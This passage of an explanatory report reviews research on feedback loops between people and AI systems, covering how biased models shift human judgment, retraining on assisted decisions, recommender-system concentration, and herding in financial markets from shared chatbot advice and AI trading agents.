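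People thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally. If doctors were asked whether a model had changed their judgment, they might therefore report mostly the ways it had helped.

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular system that makes images from written descriptions. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 percent showed White men. Participants looked at six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32 percent of the time before seeing a selection of the AI's pictures and 38 percent afterwards. In a group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28 to 27 percent. Each set of pictures appeared for a second and a half, about as long as people look at an image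 while scrolling on a phone.

AI advice can also push people away from a stereotype. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, simulated AI recommendations that matched gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped than they had been without advice, and recommendations that went against the stereotypes reversed the pattern. The researchers repeated this with twice as many people, aiming for 96 in each group, and got the same result. Participants could see the recommendations while choosing, so some may simply have gone along with the advice.

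### A curve that predicts where retraining leads

Sühr and colleagues start with a company that, much like the clinic, retrains its model on decisions its experts made with the model's help. The company never learns the ground truth, so it judges each model by how well it matches the experts.

Let q be the quality of a model's answers, measured against the truth. Let C(q) be the quality of people's answers when they work with that model. Sühr and colleagues call C the collaborative characteristic function. If each new model reproduces people's latest answers perfectly, its quality is

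qₜ₊₁ = C(qₜ)

On a graph with the model's quality along the bottom and people's assisted quality up the side, the two are equal on the 45-degree line. Where the curve C is above this line, people improve on the model's answers, and the next model is better. Where C is below it, people make the answers worse, and the next model is worse too. Quality stops changing where C meets the line, which is a stable point for the company.

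The curve of people's accuracy with a model's help can cross the line where they are exactly as accurate as the model more than once. Whether later models improve can then depend on how accurate the first one is. Suppose doctors using a model that is right 60 percent of the time are right only 55 percent of the time, because they defer to it too often. With a 70 percent model they reach 70 percent, and with an 80 percent model they reach 86 percent, because it detects problems they would have missed. A clinic that starts slightly above 70 percent improves with each round of retraining, while one that starts slightly below gets worse. In both clinics the models would agree closely with the doctors, so neither clinic could tell from its records whether it was getting better or worse.

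### Packing a knapsack with an AI's help

To measure part of such a curve, Sühr and colleagues chose the knapsack problem because it is hard for people but has a known best answer. Participants saw 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and had three minutes to pack the most valuable set they could without exceeding a weight limit. Their score was the value of the items they packed as a percentage of the highest possible value. Each participant was given ten problems, and the researchers analysed the results of 1,289 of the 1,408 people who completed the study.

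Some participants worked alone, and others saw a suggested solution from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72 to 92 percent. People with the weakest model scored 89.4 percent, 17.5 points above the model. People with the best model scored 92.6 percent, only 0.5 points above it, and the difference was not statistically significant. People's scores therefore stay above the model's from 72 percent until the two meet at about 92 percent, which Sühr and colleagues take to be the stable point.

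Getting there would take few rounds of retraining. If results fall on a straight line between those for the weakest and best models, a company that started with the weakest would have an 89 percent model after one round and a 92 percent model after two.

Most of the 17.5-point gain reflects what people could already do without a model. Those who worked alone under the same payment scheme scored 90.9 percent. The weakest model seems to have lowered people's scores by 1.5 points, though that difference could be chance, and the best model raised them by 1.7 points. So the loop would bring a poor model up to roughly human level and then a little beyond it.

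People also sometimes submitted the worse of the two solutions, even though the screen showed the value of both their own and the AI's. They lost more value this way as the models improved. They followed good models more often than bad ones, but when they rejected a good model's solution, their own was more likely to be worse. If everyone had submitted the better solution, the whole curve and the stable point would have been higher.

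This may matter most for models better than any in the study. People can improve the answers of a model that scores 98 percent only slightly, but they can make them much worse. If they overruled it as often and in the same way as they overruled the 92 percent model, the curve would fall below the line, and retraining on their answers would make the model worse. On a stricter measure, the share of problems solved perfectly, people did better than every model in the study. But people working alone solved only about 20 percent of the problems perfectly, and the weaker models almost none, so this result is weak evidence of what would happen with models that score near 100 percent.

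Sühr and colleagues found that bonuses made no significant difference to people's scores. They offered different groups no bonus, or 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above 70, and the average scores were all between 88.6 and 90.0 percent. They tested the bonuses only on people who had no AI, so a bonus might still make people more careful about comparing their solution with the model's. However, Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to people checking an AI's suggestions, and it made no consistent difference there either.

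### Why the two sets of results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. The face network was slightly more accurate than the people it had learned from. That would count as progress on Sühr and colleagues' graph, which plots only overall quality, but the surplus of "sad" answers grew from 3 points to 15. A clinic's model could likewise become more accurate on average while getting worse on the kind of pneumonia that its doctors tend to miss.

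The tasks also differ in how easily people can check the AI's answer. Someone packing a knapsack can see what a solution is worth, so a bad suggestion is easy to recognise, but someone who has seen twelve faces for half a second has only a vague impression to compare with the network's answer. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments and found that people and AI worked better together when people learned afterwards whether each answer had been right. Although the studies it compared varied in other ways too, this suggests that laboratory results may make people look worse at using AI than they could be, because most experiments don't give them this feedback. A survey cited in the paper found that only six of 124 studies did. Many doctors also lack such feedback, since they seldom hear what happened to a patient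 they sent home.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a more general account of when people do better or worse with an AI. An AI helps most when it has information that the person lacks. If both rely on the same information, the AI's agreement adds little, and people who treat it as independent confirmation become too confident. This overlap could be a particular problem in the feedback loop, because a model trained on doctors' diagnoses has learned mainly from what doctors already noticed.

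Noise in the labels is another reason the results differ. Sühr and colleagues assume that each new model exactly reproduces the quality of people's answers. If it doesn't, they explain, the 45-degree line in effect tilts, and some of the people's improvement may not reach the next model. The face experiment shows how badly a real network can distort the answers it learns from when each case has only one hasty label.

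Networks trained on human judgments can do much better than that. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, an experiment from November 2026, used a network that learned to recognise cancerous white blood cells from the judgments of skilled annotators. The annotators gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and the developers pooled these probabilities and recalibrated them to match how often the cells really were cancerous. The network was right 94 percent of the time.

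In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged images of cells without help, practised with a neural network's predictions, and then judged new images without them. They were far too confident at first, with nearly half of their answers at or below 10 percent or at or above 90 percent. One group practised with the network's original probabilities, which were less certain than its accuracy justified because it had learned a human-like level of certainty from the annotators' recalibrated judgments. When this group later worked alone, the gap between their confidence and their accuracy was about a third smaller. The gap did not shrink in two other groups, which saw the same predictions either as yes-or-no answers or with probabilities as confident as the network's accuracy justified.

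The chain ran from people to a network to new people, as in the face experiment, and it left the new people with better judgment. They did not improve more than the other groups at telling the cells apart, so they may mainly have learned to be less certain about everything. The recalibration also used the ground truth, which a clinic training a network on its own doctors' diagnoses would not have.

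The quality of the first model matters in a less obvious way than the curve suggests, because a model that is roughly as good as its users and slightly wrong in a consistent direction may be the most worrying kind. The weakest knapsack model did little harm because it was so bad that people could see they were doing better. The face network was about as good as the people using it, and its modest bias was hard to notice. People took on about three quarters of that bias over 300 arrays, but only about a fifth of the dot program's much larger bias over 150 trials. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

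### The experiment that is still missing

Neither team retrained a model over several rounds on the changing judgment of the people who used it. Glickman and Sharot ran the loop only once, training a network on people's judgments and then having new people interact with it. Sühr and colleagues trained all six of their models on perfect solutions instead of people's answers, because running successive rounds would have cost more and left more room for error. They later checked that models trained on their participants' solutions covered a similar range of quality. But they read their 92 percent figure off a curve, and nobody has observed a model reaching it.

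No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have closed this gap, though several come close. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), people corrected a face-detection system over three rounds, and the researchers told some of them that it would update on their corrections between rounds. The study measured how accurate people thought the system was and how much they trusted it, but not whether their own judgment changed.

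*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) followed people over several generations, each learning from the one before. Populations whose first generation included AI players earned more than all-human populations in every later generation. This is good evidence that people can pass on something useful they learned from an AI. But nobody trained a new AI on what the later generations did, so the experiment leaves out the step in which a model could have learned their mistakes.

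Other experiments repeat the cycle without people. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes ten generations of language models, each trained on text from the one before. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), populations of AI agents see recommendations based on what earlier agents chose, but the models never change. That paper proposes mixed populations of people and AI as a next step.

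Real chatbots do go through the whole cycle, and *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) looked for signs of it in people's conversations with GPT models. The range of ideas in users' messages dropped after the release of new versions and stayed lower. The researchers call this the first real-world evidence of a loop that reinforces users' beliefs. It is suggestive, but the range may also have dropped because new versions attracted different users or led existing users to use them for different things, and messages to a chatbot are an indirect measure of what people believe.

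The face task would be a good place to run the full loop because it already produces two opposing effects. People who worked alone lost their bias with practice, while the network exaggerated the bias in its labels and passed it on to the people who worked with it. Training a second network on those people's answers would begin to show which effect is stronger. Ten rounds with 50 new people in each would take 500 participants, fewer than either team recruited. Keeping the same people for all ten rounds would be harder but closer to the clinic, where doctors carry their experience from one year to the next.

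## What do recommender systems show about repeated retraining?

Companies have run the full loop on their customers for years, though nobody has run it for ten rounds in a laboratory. A recommender system predicts which films, songs or products a person will choose and shows those first. The company records what the person chooses and trains the next version on those records. Netflix has been developing its recommender for about twenty years. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Netflix viewing totalled 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026 and that recommendations lead to about 80 percent of viewing.

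People can choose only from what they notice, so records of their choices reflect what the system showed them as well as what they like. Researchers call this exposure bias. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimated its size with a statistical model of two million Netflix users. Recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that the user watches it. Netflix targets its recommendations, and the users it picks for a title watch it far more often than average users who don't get the recommendation. About half of that gap comes from the recommendation, and the other half exists because those users were already likelier to watch the title. A developer who treated every view as a sign of taste would mistake the system's influence for people's preferences, as the imaginary clinic does when it stores assisted diagnoses as the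 doctors' own.

### Early simulations

Outside researchers have little access to platforms' data, so most research on this loop uses simulations. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017), an influential early example, simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items appeared in every round, and each user picked one item based on their own taste and how high the item ranked in their recommendations. Because the researchers had invented the tastes, they could calculate how much each user enjoyed each choice and compare the results with those of an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes.

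With a recommender trained only once, similar users' choices overlapped slightly more than under the ideal recommender, but the excess soon faded. With one retrained every round, the overlap kept growing, and enjoyment did not rise to match. An item that a few users happen to pick moves up the lists of similar users, who pick it partly because it is near the top. Retraining then counts those picks as further evidence that such users like it. The users who enjoyed their choices least were generally those whose choices had converged most.

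This simulation records only one choice per user per round, and nothing shows whether users would have enjoyed the items they never tried. Retraining may therefore not settle on users' tastes, although one might expect it to from Hardt's result, since the tastes are fixed and provide a stable signal.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models users whose tastes change. In its simulation, clicking on an item slightly raises a person's interest in it, and ignoring it lowers their interest by the same amount. Someone who is slightly more likely to click than not therefore gains interest on average, which makes the next click more likely. Jiang and colleagues proved that under fairly mild conditions of this sort, a person's interest in an item that keeps appearing drifts without limit, towards either fascination or dislike.

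In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, interests drifted fastest under recommenders that knew exactly what the person liked, and slowest under random recommendations. A recommender can prevent the drift by showing each item only a limited number of times, but then it needs a steady supply of new items. The theory leaves out boredom, even though hearing a song 500 times doesn't usually make people want to hear it more. The researchers acknowledge that how real interests change is mostly unknown.

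### Does variety rise or fall?

Some studies have found that recommenders increase the variety of items each person consumes but reduce the variety consumed by the group as a whole, a pattern called the diversity paradox. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) show how this could happen using an example of four people who each consume a different item (A, B, C or D). If a recommender leads all four to consume only A and B, each person goes from one item to two, but the group goes from four to two.

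In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (October 2025), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues simulated Amazon shoppers. The more often shoppers followed recommendations, the more varied each shopper's purchases were after two years. Under most recommenders, purchases overall were also more concentrated on a few products. The researchers attributed both effects to the feedback loop.

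Four months later, the same group revised the first half of that conclusion in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). They trained eight recommenders on the early months of real records from 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They then simulated two years of choices, retraining the recommenders every month.

Each time a simulated person chooses something, they pick from the recommender's list of 20 items with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise they pick from a mixture of popular items, their own past favourites and random unfamiliar ones. The researchers tried adoption rates from 0, where everyone ignores the recommender, to 1, where everyone always follows it.

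They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a person has consumed every item in their history equally often and approaches 1 if a few items dominate. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates spread their listening clearly more evenly under all eight recommenders, while the differences on Amazon were small. But when the researchers held the adoption rate fixed and followed people over time, individual variety fell steadily in both datasets under every recommender. They concluded that the gain in variety was illusory.

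That conclusion goes too far, because variety also fell at an adoption rate of 0, where the recommender influenced nobody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average Gini coefficient rises from 0.40 to 0.60 among people who ignore recommendations and from 0.30 to 0.50 among people who follow them. Choices become less varied in both groups, but people who follow recommendations have more variety throughout, and following them causes none of the decline. The October comparison correctly measured the effect of following recommendations more often, but it was wrongly presented as a description of what happens as the loop runs.

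Part of the decline probably comes from the rule for independent choices, which keeps offering people their own past favourites. The measure may contribute too, because repeat purchases build up in a person's history. Someone who has bought coffee, soap and batteries once each has a Gini coefficient of 0. If they buy coffee twice more, it rises to 0.27, even though they still use the same three products.

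The findings about collective variety are firmer because they hold when the comparison is with an adoption rate of 0. On Amazon, one recommender raised the Gini coefficient for all purchases together from 0.71 when nobody followed it to 0.95 when everybody did. Under that recommender, coffee sales were 36 percent higher at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, and sales of electrical outlets were 86 percent lower. Three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the overlap between different people's purchases. On Last.fm, where people had far more items to choose from, the overlap rose by at most 15 percent.

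### What retraining adds

Barlacchi and colleagues retrained every recommender, so their simulation can't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of having a recommender at all. In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of each recommender, one retrained every week and one trained only at the start. They used phone location data to simulate where several thousand residents of each of four American metropolitan areas went to eat, and ran each version for about three years.

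Without retraining, 5 to 30 percent of restaurants and other food venues ended up with no visits from the simulated residents, depending on the area and the algorithm. With retraining, the share was 21 to 71 percent. The retrained recommenders learned only from the previous four months of visits, so a restaurant that nobody visited in that time disappeared from the data, and the system stopped recommending it. In the main simulation, residents followed the recommendations on every trip, so the restaurant could not get new visits that would return it to the data. Real restaurants also get visits from passers-by, so the true losses would presumably be smaller.

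The effect of retraining on income segregation depended on the algorithm. Weng and colleagues also measured whether residents ate alongside people of all incomes or mostly one income group. An algorithm that sent people back to their usual places left them 15 to 21 percent more segregated than in reality, and retraining caused about three quarters of the increase. Two algorithms that relied more on other people's visits made residents less segregated than in reality, and retraining reduced segregation further. In these cases, retraining strengthened a tendency the algorithm already had.

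A company that chose among the algorithms in the usual way, by how well they predicted past visits, would have picked the most segregating one in all four areas. People often return to the same places, so an algorithm that predicts they will is accurate, and its recommendations then make them return even more often.

### Experiments on real platforms

Field experiments can show how recommendations affect real people, but their results on variety conflict. Holtz and colleagues studied about 850,000 Spotify users who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, some users saw ten podcasts matched to their taste in music, while others saw the ten most popular among people of their own age, gender and country. Holtz and colleagues compare their results with those from Lee and Hosanagar's experiment on a retail site. Aridor and colleagues studied 8.6 million Netflix subscribers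 for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during the experiment.

| Platform | What the experiment compared | Variety within each person's choices | Variety across everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify podcasts | Personal recommendations with popular podcasts | Down 11.5% | Up 6% |
| Retail site | A recommender with no recommender | Unchanged or slightly up | Down |
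| Netflix | An improving recommender with a frozen one | 1.2% more titles per person | Concentration of viewing down 1.2% |

Only the retail experiment found the diversity paradox, and the Spotify experiment found the reverse. Holtz and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because the algorithms, settings and measures differed. For example, they counted podcast categories, while Lee and Hosanagar counted product sales. The comparison groups probably matter too. A list of popular podcasts steers everyone in a demographic group towards the same ten shows, so almost any personalised list would make listening vary more from person to person.

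The Netflix improvements moved viewing from the most popular 5 percent of titles to moderately popular ones and hardly affected the least popular half. The changes are small, but they come from only two months of routine improvements. Zielnicki and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, estimate that returning to the kind of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier would make viewing 37.5 percent more concentrated, while random recommendations would make it only 2.5 percent less concentrated.

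Netflix's feedback loop therefore seems unlikely to have caused the runaway concentration that some simulations produce. But the estimate for random recommendations assumes that people keep their current tastes, which years of recommendations may have helped to form.

The Spotify experiment provides weak evidence that recommendations affect what people look for on their own. Among users who found podcasts in other parts of the app, where both groups saw the same recommendations, those who got personal recommendations elsewhere also listened to a range about 3 percent narrower. Claussen and colleagues found a similar spillover on a news website. Holtz and colleagues think personal recommendations may change people's preferences. A simpler possibility is that people discovered a podcast through a recommendation and later searched for more episodes.

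None of these experiments tested retraining. Spotify did not update its recommendations during the two weeks, and Netflix compared newer algorithms with older ones. A direct test would run for many rounds and give one group a model that never retrains and another group a model that retrains only on that group's choices. No platform seems to have published such a test.

### From taste to expert judgment

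Nobody can check a choice of podcast against a correct answer. Someone who finds a favourite and stops trying others has less variety but may be happier. Even Chaney and colleagues say that convergence is not bad in itself, since people with similar tastes would make some of the same choices with ideal recommendations.

Recommendations have no correct answer to check against, so the closest substitutes are signs that people were satisfied. Netflix's improvements increased the number of titles people watched for at least half an hour, or to the end if the title was shorter, by 1.3 percent, and people liked the average title about as much as before. But we can't tell from these measures whether people would have been more satisfied with something Netflix never showed them. So when a recommender narrows people's choices, this is evidence that people have become less independent, but not that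 their judgment has become less accurate.

In medicine, convergence can be an improvement. If ten doctors read the same scan and give four different diagnoses, at least some of them are wrong, and a good model would help them agree. The endless drift that Jiang and colleagues describe is also less plausible for diagnoses than for tastes. Hearing a song often can make a person love it, but diagnosing pneumonia more often doesn't give more patients the disease, and a laboratory test can contradict the diagnosis.

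Exposure bias carries over to expert decisions. If a clinic's model never suggests a rare disease and no doctor enters it for a year, the next model has no example to learn from, and the disease drops out, as a restaurant does from a recommender system when nobody visits it. Doctors can still diagnose the disease without the model's suggestion, but this helps only if they do so often enough to keep it in the records.

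Developers may not notice the loss when they test a new model. Chaney and colleagues point out that choices made under one recommender favour similar recommenders in later tests. Diagnoses made with a model's help would likewise favour similar models, unless the clinic corrected for that model's influence.

Other AI systems can also make people's judgments less independent, and the evidence from recommenders may understate this effect. A recommender can show different things to different people, which is probably how Spotify's personal lists made listeners less alike. A diagnostic model normally gives every doctor who opens a scan the same answer, and traders who ask one model about the same share may also get much the same answer. The closest equivalent among recommenders is one that shows everyone the most popular items. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, that recommender made users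 as a whole most alike.

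## What do financial markets show about shared AI advice?

Suppose a thousand people ask the same chatbot whether to sell a company's shares after a disappointing profit report. If the chatbot's answers are too gloomy, many of them may sell at once, without knowing what the others are doing, and push the price below what the company is worth. Financial markets are a good place to look for this loss of independence because prices combine many people's judgments within minutes and can later turn out to be wrong.

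### Copying other people and sharing a source

Herding means acting on what others do, or on a shared source, instead of on one's own information. The standard example of copying others is the information cascade. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, describes a simple version. An asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and people decide in turn whether to buy or sell it at a price of 50. Each person has a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time. They can see earlier trades but not the hints behind them.

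If the first two people buy, the third can infer that both had good hints. If the third person's own hint is bad, it cancels one of the good hints, but the other still makes the asset 70 percent likely to be worth 100, so buying makes sense. The third person would have bought with either hint, so the purchase tells the fourth person nothing new, and the fourth and everyone after also buy. If people follow their own hint whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, the crowd ends up on the wrong side about 16 percent of the time, while a majority vote of a hundred such hints would almost never be wrong.

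A moving price can prevent such cascades. Suppose a dealer raises the price after each purchase to reflect what the purchase reveals. After two purchases, the price is about 84. A third person with a bad hint values the asset at 70, so they sell, and everyone learns that the hint was bad. Cascades can still form if the dealer is unsure whether the traders know anything and moves the price too slowly.

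The price gives less protection when people share a source. Suppose the same chatbot gives three people the same good hint, and each buys the asset without copying the others. A dealer who mistook these for three independent purchases would raise the price to about 93, although a single good hint makes the asset worth only 70 on average.

### Why shared errors don't cancel

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a short formula to show what sharing does to a crowd's errors. Let σ² be the variance of each trader's error, N the number of traders, and ρ the average correlation between two traders' errors. The variance of the average error is

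(1 − ρ)·σ²/N + ρ·σ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. Suppose each trader typically misjudges a share's value by $10. If 100 traders make independent errors, their average is typically off by $1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by $7.11, and with a million traders it would still be off by $7.07.

Investors normally protect themselves from mispriced shares by holding many different ones, so that the overpriced and underpriced shares tend to offset each other. This doesn't help if one mistaken view moves all the prices in the same direction, a problem economists call systematic risk.

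### When ChatGPT stopped working

The most direct evidence from a real market comes from ChatGPT outages, when investors suddenly lost access to the chatbot. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) identified 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with American trading hours. They lasted between 16 minutes and six and a half hours. For each of 2,340 companies' shares, the study compared every five-minute window of an outage with the same window on the previous five trading days. It focused on retail investors, meaning individuals who trade with their own money.

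| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | Down 5.6% |
| Number of retail trades | Down 6.3% |
| How far retail orders leaned toward buying or selling | No significant change |
| Volatility specific to one company | Down 12.1% |
| Volatility shared by an industry | Down 20.6% |
| Volatility shared by the whole market | Down 27.5% |

Investors' opinions also seem to have diverged more during outages, but the evidence is indirect because the three measures of disagreement are based on unusual trading volume, not on asking investors what they thought. The study didn't find a more obvious sign of herding, which would be retail orders leaning more heavily to one side when ChatGPT is working. The balance between buying and selling did fluctuate more during outages, but by little more than 1 percent.

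The evidence that shares moved together is stronger. Within an industry, the main common pattern accounted for 20.8 percent of five-minute price movements on ordinary days and 14.1 percent during ChatGPT outages. One would expect this drop if ChatGPT normally gives many investors similar views about many companies at once.

Shared views could still be an improvement if they were better informed. To test this, Xiaoxue He looked at prices after heavy retail selling. If the sellers had known something important, the price should have stayed down. On ordinary days it fell further for about a quarter of an hour, then recovered over the next three to five days, which suggests that people had overreacted. This pattern was weaker during ChatGPT outages, although most of the differences were only marginally significant. Prices did not reverse in this way after heavy buying. Retail investors also traded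 more against the previous night's price movement during outages, which tends to steady prices.

The fall in market-wide volatility is surprisingly large for a 5.6 percent drop in retail trading. Outages also cut off professional traders and journalists, so retail investors may not have caused all of the fall. The study has 1.56 million observations, but market-wide volatility at any moment is the same for every share, so this result depends on 21 outages and about a hundred comparison periods. The reported margin of error runs from a fall of about 9 percent to one of about 46 percent.

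A check on the trading results also leaves some doubt. When the study treated the day before each outage as the outage, retail volume appeared to fall by 2.4 percent. That fall was not statistically significant, but it was more than two fifths the size of the fall during actual outages.

The limits stated in He's study include a lack of data on individual accounts, so the study can't show that the people who used ChatGPT were the ones whose trades became more alike. It also doesn't show what they asked or what ChatGPT answered. It covers only one provider, so it would underestimate the effect of AI advice as a whole if some investors switched to another chatbot during outages.

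Other research is more favourable to ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues studied ChatGPT outages and found that the tool helped people make better-informed trades. Even-Tov and colleagues studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT and found that investors' holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile during the ban. These results can be consistent with herding, because each person's portfolio may become more varied while different people's portfolios become more alike, as in some of the research on recommenders.

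### AI agents that rarely follow the crowd

In 2023 and 2024, people who consulted a chatbot usually placed the trade themselves. Now some let AI agents trade for them. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), the trading app Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents trade by September 2026.

Hansen and Lee tested whether such agents would follow the crowd. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino in which 32 finance professionals in London played a trading game much like the cascade example. Their players were AI agents running on one of four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

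| | Finance professionals | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal when the price adjusted fully | 46% | 61% |
| Followed their own signal when the price adjusted slowly | 51% | 97% |
| Decisions that formed part of a cascade | About 20% | 0 to 9% |

The few cascades that the AI agents formed went against the crowd. In one round, several sales had driven the price from 50 to about 16, a strong sign that the asset was worthless. One agent considered what to do with a bad signal and calculated from that signal alone that the asset was worth 30, so it chose to buy. In nearly two thirds of their written explanations, the agents ignored earlier trades.

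So the agents were independent partly because they ignored useful information. When the price adjusted slowly, copying others would have paid off in more than a third of their decisions, but they never did. In another version, Hansen and Lee told the agents when copying was the best choice. The agents then copied in 47 percent of decisions, and their average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A company that tuned its agents for profit might therefore bring herding back. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025 and are much weaker than today's.

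The experiment gave each agent its own signal, so its result doesn't contradict the outage study. People who ask ChatGPT about a share may all get the same signal. If they follow it, they will all do the same thing, even if they ignore one another. Hansen and Lee say their definition of herding excludes the risk that widespread use of similar models makes markets move together.

Another of their experiments shows how this could happen. In the original game, a white signal was good and a blue one bad. When the researchers made red good and green bad, reversing the usual association, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, even though the instructions explained the colours. The agents could all make the same mistake without copying one another because they were running on the same model.

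Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that when many agents depend on one underlying model, a fault in that model creates a risk that adding more agents can't reduce. The argument is theoretical and its numbers are illustrative, so it doesn't show how large the risk is in any actual market.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Using several models would help if they made different mistakes. To find out whether they do, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. Each scenario stated a share's price and true value, along with recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, the researchers worked out how strongly its trades responded to the gap between price and value. They then compared the part of each trade that this gap did not explain across models.

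The leftovers were more alike among more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Given the correlation across all seven models, about half the variance of a single model's leftover would remain, however many copies joined the market. This suggests that buying from several leading AI companies may protect less than one might hope.

But matching leftovers may not be shared mistakes, since two good models that both respond sensibly to an analyst's view will also have matching leftovers. The 21 pairs in the comparison also came from only seven models, so they provide much less independent evidence than 21 separate measurements would. Wang and Saxena cite a more direct example from a prediction market, where ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

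Ross and colleagues also put AI traders into a simulated market. When the AI traders had accurate information, prices followed the share's true value more closely as they replaced traders who bought and sold at random. This was an easy test, since the AI traders could see the true value. In another version, all the AI traders also read commentary claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When every trader was an AI, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent when the commentary was neutral.

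Agents that react to prices in the same way can deepen a crash even when nobody misleads them. Wang and Saxena simulated a crash the size of the one in 2010, when American share prices briefly collapsed. When they added 400 agents running on a model that sells when prices fall, the drop grew from 9.2 to 17.3 percent.

The simulations show that the same agreement between models can make prices more or less accurate, depending on whether the shared information is right. They don't show how often real trading agents share a false belief, or whether enough other traders would bet against it.

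### Copying the analysts

Shared errors can also come from the people whose work the models read. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) gave language models 8,868 analyst reports on companies and asked for their own rating of each share as bullish, neutral or bearish. Each report opened with a sentence giving the analyst's rating. GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87.4 percent of the time when the researchers removed that sentence and 94.6 percent when they left it in. The models also tended to follow false ratings the researchers inserted, even though the rest of the report contradicted them.

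The analysts' ratings were inaccurate. They had rated 72 percent of the shares bullish and almost none bearish, but when Hu and Zhao classified the same shares by their later returns, only 30 percent were bullish and another 30 percent were bearish. When the models saw the analysts' ratings, they were right about 33 percent of the time, roughly the same as the analysts and as random guessing among the three ratings.

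If analysts ask these models for a second opinion, they may get their own optimism back and mistake it for independent support. If they then publish more bullish reports, those reports will enter the training data of later models. That would close a feedback loop, but the experiment tested only whether models follow analysts, not the reverse. Some financial writers use AI, and *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites work by Bradshaw and colleagues, who found that AI-generated financial analysis reduces the diversity of information. No study here traces a rating from a model to an analyst and into another model.

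### A model of how the shift could become permanent

Meng and Chen propose a mathematical model in which three processes reinforce one another as investment firms adopt AI:

- Correlated signals: firms that use AI make some of the same errors, so their errors don't cancel. Without this, widespread use of AI would create no shared risk in the model.
- Feedback: a wrong price changes what a company is really worth. For example, a company whose share price falls may have to pay more to borrow. Without feedback, shared errors make prices more volatile, but nothing amplifies them further.
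- Skill loss: people who rely on AI become worse at judging investments themselves. Without this, firms would go back to their own judgment as soon as the incentives changed.

The model combines the first two in one number, r:

r = φ·ρ·β / λ

Here φ is the share of firms using AI, ρ the correlation of their signals, β the strength of the feedback, and λ how far an order moves the price. Each pricing error causes another r times as large, so the total is 1/(1 − r) times the initial error. If r is 0.35, losses in a crash are 1.54 times what they would otherwise be.

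Dividing by λ is hard to justify. A lower λ means that orders move prices less, which should make shared errors less harmful, but in this formula it makes them more harmful. Meng and Chen assume that λ falls as firms adopt AI and describe this as the market losing depth, although by their own definition a lower λ means a deeper market. The outage study is also evidence against their assumption, since trades moved prices 15 percent less when ChatGPT was unavailable.

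The argument about skill loss doesn't depend on that formula. In the model, fund managers adopt AI partly because they could lose their jobs if they went their own way and did worse than their peers. Suppose a firm's own analysts earn it 2 percentage points a year more than the AI would, and its manager considers the career risk of being different as bad as losing 1.5 points a year. The manager keeps relying on the analysts. If the career risk rises to 2.5 points, the manager switches to AI. Several years later, the risk is back at 1.5 points, but the analysts are out of practice and their advantage has shrunk to 1 point. The manager now stays with AI, although the same career risk was too small to justify switching before. In Meng and Chen's simulation, the shift to AI took about eight years, and the shift back took more than fifteen.

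How long the shift would last depends on the model's assumptions about skill. Under the basic rule, the variance of people's errors grows by up to 2 percent per period and never shrinks, even if they stop using AI. In a more detailed version, they can recover with practice. A period in the simulation is roughly a trading day, so if the basic rule applies daily, the error variance of someone who gives AI half the weight in their decisions would double in about 70 trading days. The Norwegian doctors, by contrast, showed no significant loss of skill after using AI for much longer.

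### How far do the fund data support it?

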